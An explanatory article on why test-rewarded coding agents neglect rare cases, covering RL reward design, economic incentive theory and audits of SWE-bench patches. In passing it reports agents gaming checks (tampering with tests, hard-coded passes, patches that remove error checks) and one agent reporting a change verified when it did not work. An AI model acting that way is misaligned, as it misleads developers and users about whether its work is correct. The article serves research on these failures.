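# Why AI Coding Agents Neglect Rare Cases, and Whether Training Can Make Them Thorough

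## How coding agents are trained on tests, and what the tests miss

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files, running commands, and using the output to choose its next step. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text and code. They then commonly add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. For software, the score usually comes from tests, which are small programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. OpenAI (2025) reported using reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent. One aim was a model that "iteratively runs tests until passing results are achieved".

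Tests check only a sample of what software has to do. A specification may require correct behaviour on an empty file, a full disk or a dropped connection, and the tests may try none of these. A rare case is an input or situation that the specification covers but that seldom comes up in ordinary use or in tests. An agent that learns from test results gets no direct feedback on the rare cases the tests omit. How much this matters depends on what the tests contain and how the training algorithm uses their results.

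### From a task to an update

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one coding model was trained. Each task consists of a description of the wanted change, a working code repository, and a set of tests. Most tasks come from changes that programmers made to real projects, with the programmers' own edit as a known solution and the tests they added with it as the check. The agent starts from the repository as it was before the change and produces a patch (a set of edits), which counts as correct "if and only if it passes all validation tests". The developers also rewrote the task descriptions and took the stated requirements mainly from the tests, so a rare case that the tests skip may also be missing from the written requirements.

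A test suite is the full set of tests that a piece of code must pass. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of test in the suites used to train repository agents. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the agent has made the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and check that the change hasn't broken existing behaviour. In the training set the paper examines, pass-to-pass tests far outnumber fail-to-pass tests for most tasks, so only a few tests check the new behaviour.

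*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from this sort of training, sets out the loop in its plainest form. The agent issues a command, receives the output, issues another, and continues until it submits. Then the test suite runs on the finished work. If $o_t$ is 1 when the patch passes test $t$ and 0 when it fails, the reward for a suite of $m$ tests is the product

$$R = o_1 \times o_2 \times \cdots \times o_m ,$$

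which is 1 if every test passes and 0 if even one fails.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result. When a program such as a test suite computes it, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which took an existing training method and replaced its reward model, a learned scorer of answers, with a function that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* applied this to mathematics and to following instructions. For code, test suites do the checking, and Xu and colleagues call the all-tests-pass reward "a standard recipe" for software agents. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that the results of running code are the main source of reward for code generation, program repair and the resolution of reported issues.

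The reward still has to change the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an algorithm that several coding projects have since adopted, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO); *CodeMidas* (2026), for instance, pairs it with rewards from automatically written tests. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, and these earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt then receives an advantage:

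$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reports the training of a reasoning model with GRPO, used 16 attempts per question. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Under an outcome reward, that single number applies to everything the model wrote in the attempt, so careful and careless lines in a passing program receive the same reinforcement.

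If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, there is no difference to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its attempts were wrong. Developers therefore try to avoid such groups. For example, *SWE-Master* (2026), an openly described training recipe for repository agents, runs trial attempts on every issue and discards the issues that are solved every time or never.

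*SWE-Master* keeps the pass-or-fail reward but compares each attempt with the average of the other attempts and does not divide by the standard deviation. Early in training, about a fifth of the attempts ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted anything. Some of these agents kept repeating their checks, or had written themselves such strict tests that they held back their work. About 24% of the unfinished attempts had already solved the issue. The developers responded by submitting such work automatically, at half the normal reward. This was a sensible fix for a training run that was collapsing, but an agent that checks a correct patch for too long now loses half its reward.

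Some developers add other signals to the test results. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes training with PPO, an older algorithm than GRPO. The developers also use penalties for malformed commands, partial credit for failed attempts, and a learned judge that rates how the agent diagnosed the fault and verified its fix. They had found passing attempts that relied on hard-coded behaviour, tampering with tests or weak verification, and they call passing "necessary but not sufficient". Passing every test still carries the highest weight in their reward.

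Test results can also shape a model without reinforcement learning. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) ran a strong model five times on each of 10,159 programming tasks, discarded the attempts with low rewards, and trained smaller models to imitate 10,947 of the rest. The tests came mostly from the original projects, and any mistakes they missed could end up in the training examples.

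### A function that passes its tests

A small example shows how code can earn full reward and still be incomplete. The function `split(total, k)` divides a non-negative number of cents among `k` people. Its specification requires that the shares sum to the total, that they differ by at most one cent, and that a `k` below 1 raise an error. The test suite tries three inputs: (100, 4), (90, 3) and (10, 1). Here is an incomplete version in the programming language Python, where `//` divides and rounds down:

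```python
def split(total, k):
    return [total // k] * k
```

The function returns four shares of 25, three shares of 30 and one share of 10, and passes all three tests because every total in the suite divides evenly. On (10, 3) it returns three shares of 3, which loses a cent. On `k = 0` the function has no check of its own, so Python raises a division-by-zero error and the caller has to work out what was wrong. On `k = -2` it returns an empty list without raising an error.

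A complete version needs a few more lines:

```python
def split(total, k):
    if k < 1:
        raise ValueError("k must be at least 1")
    share, left = divmod(total, k)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (k - left)
```

The third line is an error path, code that runs only when something has gone wrong. The check on `k` is defensive code, which checks for or catches conditions that should not normally occur. Defensive code can also do harm by hiding failures, which is called error masking. If the check returned an empty list instead of raising an error, the program would continue with a wrong result and nobody would learn of the failure.

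The case (10, 3) is rare only in the tests. When three people split a bill, two out of every three totals leave a remainder, so a real bill-splitting program would hit this bug on its first day, while a `k` of zero might not occur for years.

An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right. In these three tests, the oracle is a stored answer, such as four shares of 25. The specification's rules could be used instead, and they would also work for inputs whose answers nobody has written down.

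The incomplete `split` is a false positive, meaning wrong or incomplete code that the test suite accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that RLVR treats a pass as ground truth, so the incomplete version earns the same reward as the complete one. A false negative is correct code that the suite rejects. Suppose a tester adds the input (10, 3) and stores 4, 3, 3 as the expected answer. A program that returns 3, 3, 4 meets the specification but fails the test. Stricter tests can therefore penalize correct code if the oracle accepts fewer answers than the specification allows.

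*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) defines the false-positive rate as the share of incorrect programs that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate as the share of correct programs that it rejects. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted programs that are incorrect. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, and the checker accepts all 90 plus 5 of the 10 incorrect ones, the false-positive rate is 50%, but only 5 of the 95 accepted programs, about 5%, are incorrect.

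Coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, is the usual measure of how thorough a test suite is. It can reveal an error path that no test has run, but not one that the programmer never wrote, so an incomplete program can score higher than a complete one. The incomplete `split` has one line in its body, which every test runs, so its line coverage is 100%. The complete version has four, and the three tests never reach the line that raises the error, so its coverage is 75%.

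The checks that developers run on training tasks would not catch the problem either. *From Repositories to Training Environments* counts a task as valid if the reference solution earns full reward and the untouched starting files earn none. The three tests for `split` meet both conditions. KAT-Coder-V2.5's developers accept an environment when more than 90% of the expected tests load and their results are the same from run to run. Both checks are useful because broken environments corrupt the reward, but neither involves running the tests on a nearly correct program.

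### Error paths in software written by people

Neglected error paths caused large systems to fail long before language models wrote code for them. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis, five widely used distributed systems, which spread data or computation across many machines. They drew the failures at random from the serious reports in the projects' issue trackers and reproduced 73 of them by hand. Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data.

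In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software explicitly signalled a non-fatal error and then mishandled it. The same was true of 25% of the other failures. In these cases, the error-handling code turned a local problem into a widespread one. The original problem could be a hardware fault, a bad setting or a bug.

Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. In 35%, the mistakes were trivial. The error handler ignored the error or only logged it, shut down the whole system in response to too broad a class of errors, or still contained a "TODO" comment. One MapReduce handler with such a comment ran only after a rare restart, and when it finally ran, it took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. In the other 23%, finding the mistake required knowledge of the particular system, but the handler was so wrong that any test that executed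 it would have revealed the fault. A further 34% of the catastrophic failures involved complex errors that the programmers had not foreseen, and simple testing helps less with those.

In all but one case the programmers had at least checked for the error. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to Java, whose compiler forces programmers to deal with many kinds of error, and partly to the nature of distributed systems, where everyone expects machines to fail. But the programmers hadn't tested how their code responded to the error. The incomplete `split` is harder to catch in this respect, because it has no handler for a test to run.

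Yuan and colleagues suggest that experienced programmers neglected these error paths because they thought some errors unimportant or impossible, found the right response hard to work out, or put new features first as a deadline approached. In HBase, one empty handler carried the comment "Will never happen", although an integer overflow could have triggered the error. The researchers also built Aspirator, a tool that checks code for the trivial mistakes. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices in nine systems, as well as five empty handlers in its own code.

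The study looks only at failures, a bias acknowledged in the paper. It leaves out the many errors that programs caught and handled properly, so the 92% is not an estimate of how often error handling is wrong. It covers only data-intensive distributed systems, and it gives no rate for AI agents because it predates them. It does show that people also neglect error paths, and that this neglect was behind most of the worst failures in these systems.

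Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it. Three broader techniques are used to find faults that hand-picked examples miss. Mutation testing makes many copies of a program, each with one small fault, and counts how many the test suite rejects. Property-based testing checks a general rule, such as "the shares sum to the total", on many automatically generated inputs. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated or altered inputs to find crashes and other faults.

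## Theory: why optimization neglects untested cases

Suppose a model trained on the three tests for `split` still writes the version that loses a cent. There are three possible explanations. The incentive explanation is that training rewards only tested behaviour, so the model has shifted its effort there and away from everything else. The missing-signal explanation is that complete and incomplete programs earn the same reward, so training carries no information about the difference. The inheritance explanation is that the model left out the same cases before reinforcement learning began, and training failed to correct it. The right fix depends on which explanation holds. More tests would supply a missing signal, but if the problem is incentives, the neglect could shift to whatever the new tests still skip.

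### Incentive: effort follows the reward

Economists had a theory of why human workers neglect unmeasured tasks decades before anyone trained a coding agent. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied a principal, such as an employer, who wants an agent to do several tasks but can measure performance on only some of them. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, and instead drill the basic skills tested on standardized exams.

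In the formal version, the teacher puts effort $t_1$ into basic skills and $t_2$ into higher-level thinking, at a personal cost $C(t_1, t_2)$, and earns $\alpha_1$ for each unit of measured performance. Raising $\alpha_1$ raises $t_1$. What happens to $t_2$ depends on the cost function. If work on one task makes the other more burdensome, the tasks are substitutes, and the teacher shifts effort away from the unmeasured one. If work on one makes the other easier, they are complements, and paying for basic skills increases both. When the principal can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, the best rate of pay is

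$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the principal of slightly more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is the amount by which extra effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. When the tasks are substitutes, $C_{12}$ is positive, so the principal should pay less for basic skills than they are worth. The principal can't pay for higher-level thinking directly, so paying less for basic skills is the only way left to encourage it.

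Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus, even for work that is easy to measure. A homeowner can easily measure whether a remodelling contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the contractor can move effort freely between the two, is happy to work up to some point without extra pay, and produces nothing of value without attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how their effort is divided and can follow the homeowner's wishes.

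A coding agent rewarded for passing tests is in roughly the teacher's position. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces the comparison between reward design and the principal-agent problem to a 2019 paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. But the fixed-wage remedy transfers poorly, because a salaried teacher already knows how to teach, while the coding model improves through the test reward and would learn nothing from a reward that was the same for every attempt.

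Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the economic argument to AI systems. Their main result uses four axioms, which state that quality has $N \geq 2$ dimensions, the evaluation covers only $K$ of them, the agent's effort responds to the evaluation, and the agent has a finite budget $B$ of effort to divide among the dimensions.

Effort $e_i$ on dimension $i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns, and the designer values the total $\sum w_i\, g_i(e_i)$. Wang and Huang then add an assumption that is not among the axioms, which they call behavioural regularity. The agent acts as if it were maximizing the same sum with each $w_i$ replaced by an effective weight:

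$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers dimension } i \\ (1-\lambda)\, w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

The evaluation gives dimension $i$ a reward weight $r_i$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's own goals, drives the agent's behaviour.

The proof uses the ratio of each effective weight to the true one. This ratio is $1-\lambda$ for an untested dimension and $1-\lambda$ plus $\lambda r_i / w_i$, which is always larger, for a tested one. An agent that divides a fixed budget optimally will equalize the weighted return on the last unit of effort across all dimensions, because otherwise it could gain by moving some effort. Suppose it gave an untested dimension at least as much effort as the designer would. Because that dimension has the lowest ratio, equal returns would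 require at least the designer's level of effort on every other dimension, and more than that on the tested ones. The total would exceed the budget, so the untested dimension must get less effort than the designer would give it.

Take two dimensions of equal value, $w_1 = w_2 = 1$: behaviour that the tests check, and rare cases that they don't. Let quality be the square root of effort, the budget 1, the reward weight on the tested dimension 1, and $\lambda = 0.8$. The effective weights are $0.8 + 0.2 = 1$ for the tested dimension and $0.2$ for the untested one. With square roots, the best shares of effort are proportional to the squares of the weights, so the untested dimension receives

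$$\frac{0.2^2}{1^2 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.04}{1.04} \approx 4\%$$

of the effort instead of the ideal 50%. The total value to the designer is $\sqrt{0.96} + \sqrt{0.04} \approx 1.18$, compared with $2\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$ for an even split. Quality on the tested dimension rises from 0.71 to 0.98, while quality on the rare cases falls from 0.71 to 0.20. A developer who looks only at test results sees the rise.

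None of this involves cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluation, lists putting too little effort into unmeasured quality separately from exploiting visible tests or tampering with the test environment, and warns against combining them into a single rate.

### Missing signal: when the reward cannot tell the difference

Test results can favour code that handles a rare case only if some test reaches that case. If a fraction $p$ of random inputs trigger the case, the chance that at least one of $n$ random tests reaches it is $1 - (1-p)^n$. For a case found in 1% of inputs, 3 tests give a 3% chance, 100 tests give 63%, and 299 tests are needed to reach 95%. MBPP, the collection of short Python tasks used in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, has about 3 tests per task, and an extended version has about 105.

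The formula assumes that testers pick inputs at random, so it is best read as a baseline for odd inputs that nobody thought of. A good tester would try `k = 0` on `split` straight away. Random integers will also never fill a disk or drop a connection.

When no test covers a rare case, GRPO doesn't favor attempts that handle it. Suppose all eight attempts in a group pass, but only five handle the rare case. The rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero. If only six of the eight pass, each of those six gets an advantage of about 0.58, whether or not it handles the rare case. The same would be true if the agent had unlimited time and didn't have to choose between the rare case and other work.

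Adding the missing test may not be enough. If only 1% of attempts handle the case, the chance that a group of eight contains a success is $1 - 0.99^8$, or 7.7%. In the other 92.3% of groups, every attempt fails, and under an all-tests-pass reward, a program that fails only this test scores the same as a blank file. A single pass among eight gets a large advantage, about 2.6, but training needs an average of 13 groups on the task to find a success. SWE-Master discards issues that trial attempts never solve, and a similar filter with eight trials would remove this task before training 92% of the time.

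Training can also lose correct solutions that the model started with. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculated how often a group produces an update without containing a single example of some rare correct solution. Let $\mu$ be the probability that an attempt is correct, $\tau$ the probability that it is correct in the rare way, and $N$ the group size. The probability of such an update is

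$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

The first term is the chance that the rare solution is absent. The other two remove the groups in which every attempt is correct or every attempt is wrong, since those produce no update. With $\mu$ at 50% and $\tau$ at 1%, the result is 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8, 72% for groups of 32 and 8% for groups of 256. The risk peaks at intermediate sizes because very small groups often produce no update and very large ones usually include the rare solution.

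A correct solution that repeatedly goes unsampled can become even less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so an update that raises the probability of correct solutions in the sampled group can lower the probability of correct solutions outside it. Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated on a small subset of the correct answers.

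They saw a similar pattern when they trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. With groups of 8, GRPO raised average accuracy on a single attempt from 10.9% to 37.3%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 70.5% to 64.1%. Their remedy, F-GRPO, multiplies each advantage by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the group's success rate and $\gamma$ is a setting, usually 0.5. This gives less weight to groups in which nearly every attempt succeeds. With F-GRPO, the 256-attempt figure was 70.3% and single-attempt accuracy was 38.6%.

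For code, the rare solution would be a complete program on a task where most passing programs are incomplete. The drift favours whichever kind of passing program is more common, so on a task where most are complete, it would tend to displace the incomplete ones. Drift may not explain all the losses. Success over many attempts also declined on a maze task where each maze had exactly one correct answer, so there were no alternative correct answers to lose.

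### Inheritance: the omission was there first

A model learns to code largely from programs that people wrote, and people neglect error paths too. It may therefore have the same habit before reinforcement learning begins. How training on tests affects the habit is an open question.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers a theoretical answer for policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, with a pass-or-fail reward. Under certain conditions, training converges to the always-passing model closest to the starting model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the model can represent any distribution, the trained model drops the starting model's failing outputs and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

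Suppose that out of 100 programs an untrained model writes, 60 fail the tests, 30 pass but are incomplete, and 10 pass and are complete. If training eliminates the failures and keeps the ratio between the other two groups, 100 programs from the trained model would consist of 75 that pass but are incomplete, up from 30, and 25 that are complete, up from 10. The share of passing programs that are complete is still a quarter. A model that inherits this share can therefore become more useful while also giving its users more plausible but incomplete code.

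The theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, a convex family of models (any mixture of two members is also a member), and other regularity conditions. Real neural networks may not meet these conditions. The theorem also describes the end result of training, while the sampling losses in F-GRPO occur during training.

In experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting point. Accuracy on the new task rose while scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Training on fixed example answers lowered those scores more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and attributes this to training on the model's own recent outputs. These findings support inheritance only indirectly, because they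 concern whether a model keeps unrelated skills, not whether it keeps bad habits on the task being trained.

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, compared a model before and after a further round of reinforcement learning on software tasks. They had AI readers examine 30 pairs of attempts on tasks that the original model had failed every time and the retrained one had solved. In 13 pairs, the original model had dropped or misread a requirement, and in 8 it had checked its work in a way that missed the error. On a task involving a new field in the chat application Element Web, the original model ran the existing tests, the type checker and the linters, then reported the change verified. The field did not work, and none of those checks had exercised it.

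These omissions came before that round of training, though perhaps not before all reinforcement learning, because NVIDIA had already post-trained the model. Since the pairs come from tasks the original model failed, they cannot show how common such omissions were.

### Does the incentive model fit a language model?

The proof assumes that the agent uses up a limited budget of effort, so effort spent on one dimension is unavailable for another. Agents do hit limits, as some of SWE-Master's early attempts did, but a language model can often do more work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that urging models to try hard made their output longer and improved several measures of quality together. For grant abstracts, a composite of seven quality ratings rose by 0.68 standard deviations. These were writing tasks, and the models were responding to an instruction, not a reward.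 Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a fixed budget in which one quality can improve only at another's expense. The check on `k` missing from `split` would also take only two lines.

Tested and untested quality might even be complements. The reward in Mehta and Chen's coding run depended only on whether every hidden test passed, yet after training the agent wrote its own test or scratch file in more of its attempts. The share rose from 14.3% to 32.6% on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2, but only from 82.6% to 85.9% on DeepSWE. It probably rose because an agent that cannot see the tests has to find its own mistakes to pass them. These checks could also catch mistakes that no hidden test covers.

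Wang and Huang accept that one piece of effort may improve several dimensions at once, and argue that this weakens the neglect without removing it. Their argument is compatible with Holmstrom and Milgrom's result that, when tasks are complements, rewarding the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one. That result describes how effort changes with the reward, while Wang and Huang compare the agent with an ideal one. A model could therefore become more thorough during training and still under-invest by their standard.

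The meaning of $\lambda$ is a harder problem. Wang and Huang propose to estimate it by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. But reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so a model that has learned in training to skip rare cases will skip them under both conditions, and $\lambda$ will appear to be zero. The procedure would detect a different fault, in which a model behaves better when it detects an evaluation.

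*Mapping the Evaluation Frontier* (2026) quantifies an evaluator's influence with a coupling coefficient, the normalized distance between an agent's mix of strategies under the evaluator and its mix on the task alone. The coefficient measures the size of the shift but not its direction, so it cannot show whether the shift reduced untested quality.

Even a perfect record of how an agent divides its effort would not be enough to determine $\lambda$. In the worked example, the agent spends 4% of its effort on rare cases because $\lambda$ is 0.8. An agent with $\lambda = 0$ that had learned from human code to value rare cases at 0.2 would divide its effort in the same way. The same neglect can therefore result from incentives or be inherited from human code. The equations do not distinguish these causes because they assume that an agent unaffected by evaluation shares the designer's goals exactly,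 which is not true of an untrained language model.

### Inevitable, or less than ideal?

Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but their first theorem supports only the weaker claim that, under its assumptions, untested dimensions get less effort than would be ideal, at some loss to the designer. The loss can be tiny. In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.2$, rare cases get 39% of the effort and total value falls by less than 1%. The theorem also compares the agent with an ideal agent on the same budget, and a larger budget can make up the shortfall. At the original $\lambda$ of 0.8, an agent with a budget of 13 would put as much effort into rare cases as the ideal agent does with a budget of 1. If a rare case needs only a two-line check, less than the ideal effort may well be enough.

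The older *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more drastic result. If an agent optimizes a measure that leaves out some attributes, and the process converges, every omitted attribute falls to its minimum. The same happens in the worked example at $\lambda = 1$, where rare cases get no effort and the total value is 1.00. So how badly an agent neglects untested cases depends on whether anything besides the reward keeps it working on them.

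Other impossibility results are just as sensitive to their assumptions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. A substitute reward is unhackable, in their terms, if no change in behaviour can raise it while lowering the true reward. No useful substitute is unhackable when the agent can choose from a large enough range of behaviours. If the range is finite, a useful unhackable substitute does exist under mild conditions, but a given test suite is not guaranteed to be one.

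Wang and Huang's boldest claim is that hacking becomes more severe "structurally and without bound" as agents gain tools. Their fifth axiom holds that each tool adds a dimension of quality, as does some fraction of the pairs of tools. If every pair counts, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools give at least 210. Evaluation budgets rarely grow that fast, so the share of dimensions they cover approaches zero.

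The worked example contradicts that last step. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, equal value for every dimension, and only one dimension tested, the loss is 17% of the best attainable value with two dimensions and 25% with six, but 7% with a hundred, and it keeps shrinking towards zero as more are added. When almost everything is untested, there is little tested work to draw effort away from the rest. The proof assumes that distortion always grows as coverage falls, which the first theorem does not establish. Having many untested cases is a reason to worry about a missing signal, but it does not by itself make the incentive problem worse.

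### Telling the explanations apart

A trained model's code alone cannot show which of the three explanations is correct. A gap between its scores on visible and hidden tests fits all three. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, reports that 36.6% of correct programs were slow when the reward covered only correctness, compared with 15.0% for a method that included performance in the reward. This result also fits all three explanations. Training on correctness alone may have made the first model's code slower, or the model may have already written slow code, and only a measurement from before training could show which.

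A program is robustly complete if it correctly handles everything the specification requires, whether or not a test checks it. The useful measure is the share of passing programs that are robustly complete, compared on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Counting only passing programs matters because training changes how many pass, and the tasks must stay the same because a trained model starts to pass harder ones, where complete solutions may be scarcer. The starting share also matters because the sampling drift in F-GRPO favours whatever is already common.

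| Explanation | Tasks where most passing code was complete before training | Tasks where little of it was | Other untested cases, once a test for one rare case joins the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | The complete share falls | It falls further | They get worse |
| Missing signal | It holds or drifts up | It tends to drift down, by an amount that depends on group size | No systematic change |
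| Inheritance | It holds | It stays low | No systematic change |

The most informative result would be a fall in the share of complete code on tasks where the model used to write it, because only the incentive explanation predicts this. The missing-signal and inheritance explanations are compatible, since the first explains why training does not correct an omission and the second explains where the omission came from. A share of complete code that starts low and stays low would be evidence for both.

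One before-and-after comparison outside coding points towards the incentive explanation. Mehta and Chen trained a version of their model on questions about documents, rewarding correct content, then tested it on office tasks with rules. It met 15.4 percentage points more of the required checks than the original model, but the share of tasks on which it broke at least one rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. A version whose training penalized forbidden changes broke rules less often than before. The document-trained model may have broken rules on more tasks only because it took more actions, and the office tasks were very different from its training tasks. For short coding tasks and small models, the controlled training comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* favours the inheritance explanation.

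## Audits and hidden tests: what passing code leaves undone

Researchers use two methods to measure how much passing code leaves undone. Some take programs that passed a benchmark's tests and look for inputs on which they fail. Others give an agent tests to work with, then score its finished program on hidden tests. Both methods can show that passing code is incomplete. None of these studies compares the same model before and after training, so they cannot show whether training causes the problem.

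### More tests for short programs

Liu and colleagues released EvalPlus in 2023, when most code benchmarks still consisted of short functions. They generated many new test inputs for two of these benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, using a language model and a program that altered existing inputs. They used known correct solutions to get the expected outputs. HumanEval ended up with about 80 times as many tests, and much of the code that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, report that pass rates on the two benchmarks fell by 15–20%.

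This method is easiest to apply to short functions, which take an input and return an output, so new tests are easy to write. Changes to a large project are harder to test because they can affect code in many files, and the person who asked for them has rarely written down everything they should do.

### Patches that differ from the programmers' fix

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent never sees the tests, which come from the programmers' own fix for each issue, as they do in KAT-Coder's training tasks. The programmers wrote the tests to check that one fix, not to catch every incorrect fix.

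In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the programmers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the patches failed at least one test that the programmers' fix passed.

PatchDiff is a tool for finding differences in behaviour between an agent's patch and the programmers' fix. A language model reads both and writes tests meant to pass on one and fail on the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and discards those with unreliable results. It found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches.

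A patch can behave differently and still be correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51 because it was unclear from the issue which behaviour its author wanted. From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, counting every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. Li and colleagues cite the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches, but the inspection does not support this.

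One of the wrong patches removed an error check but still passed the tests. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the point had none. The programmers corrected the condition that detects imaginary numbers. The agent instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This stopped the false error but also let through points that had imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests didn't include.

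Of the 77 patches, 21 differed from the reference because the agent had added or changed something that the programmers had not, and only 4 differed because the agent had left out a change. In 13 of the 21, the agent had explicitly handled more situations than the programmers, for example with an extra safety check. Most patches that differ from the reference are not known to be wrong, though. Among the 22 wrong ones, 11 broke something that had worked before and 6 fixed the issue for only some valid inputs. Faulty additions accounted for 8 of the 22, so extra code could cause errors as well as prevent them.

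### Test suites built to reject wrong fixes

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger sample of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote new tests for each issue, including tests for any relevant lines that the earlier tests did not run. The model then wrote wrong versions of the programmers' fix that still passed the tests, and added further tests to reject them.

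The new suites rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. Running more of the code contributed little. The model's first batch of tests exposed a wrong patch on 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests for lines not yet run raised that only to 198, while adding tests aimed at wrong fixes raised it to 251. As with `split`, a test can run a faulty line with an input that doesn't reveal the fault.

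Some of the new tests, covering 53 issues, were too strict because they required details specific to the programmers' fix. Yu and colleagues corrected those tests by hand. Excluding the 53 issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, which is the safer figure.

Yu and colleagues also inspected 100 of the rejected patches. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed edge conditions. Another 14 involved wrong types, boundary values or off-by-one errors. They suggest that training on test results encourages such shallow solutions. That is a reasonable guess, but the study provides no evidence for it because it compares patches, not training methods.

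The paper's leading example comes from Django, a web framework. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and the programmers' fix converted the password to text first. Patches from 25 agents left out this conversion, so they would fail if the password was stored as a number. The original test used only a text password. It is debatable whether the agents should have foreseen this case, since the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

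Li and colleagues started with the programmers' fixes instead of the agents' patches. They altered each fix in several ways, some using small standard edits and others using a language model that saw the existing tests and tried to pass them. On 385 of the 500 issues, or 77%, at least one altered version passed every test. That figure is the share of issues where a deliberate search found a gap in the tests, not the share of agents' patches that are wrong.

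Of the 209 versions with standard edits that still passed the tests, 55 had a condition replaced with "false", which disables whatever code the condition guards. In a sample of 77 issues, the most common reason for a gap was that the tests tried too few inputs, which was the case in 43. In 13, the tests checked only the surface of the output, and in 6 they did not cover the circumstances in which the program runs. The Django password issue is one of those 6. Its test replaces the external program with a stand-in that always succeeds, so an altered version that skipped the error check still passed.

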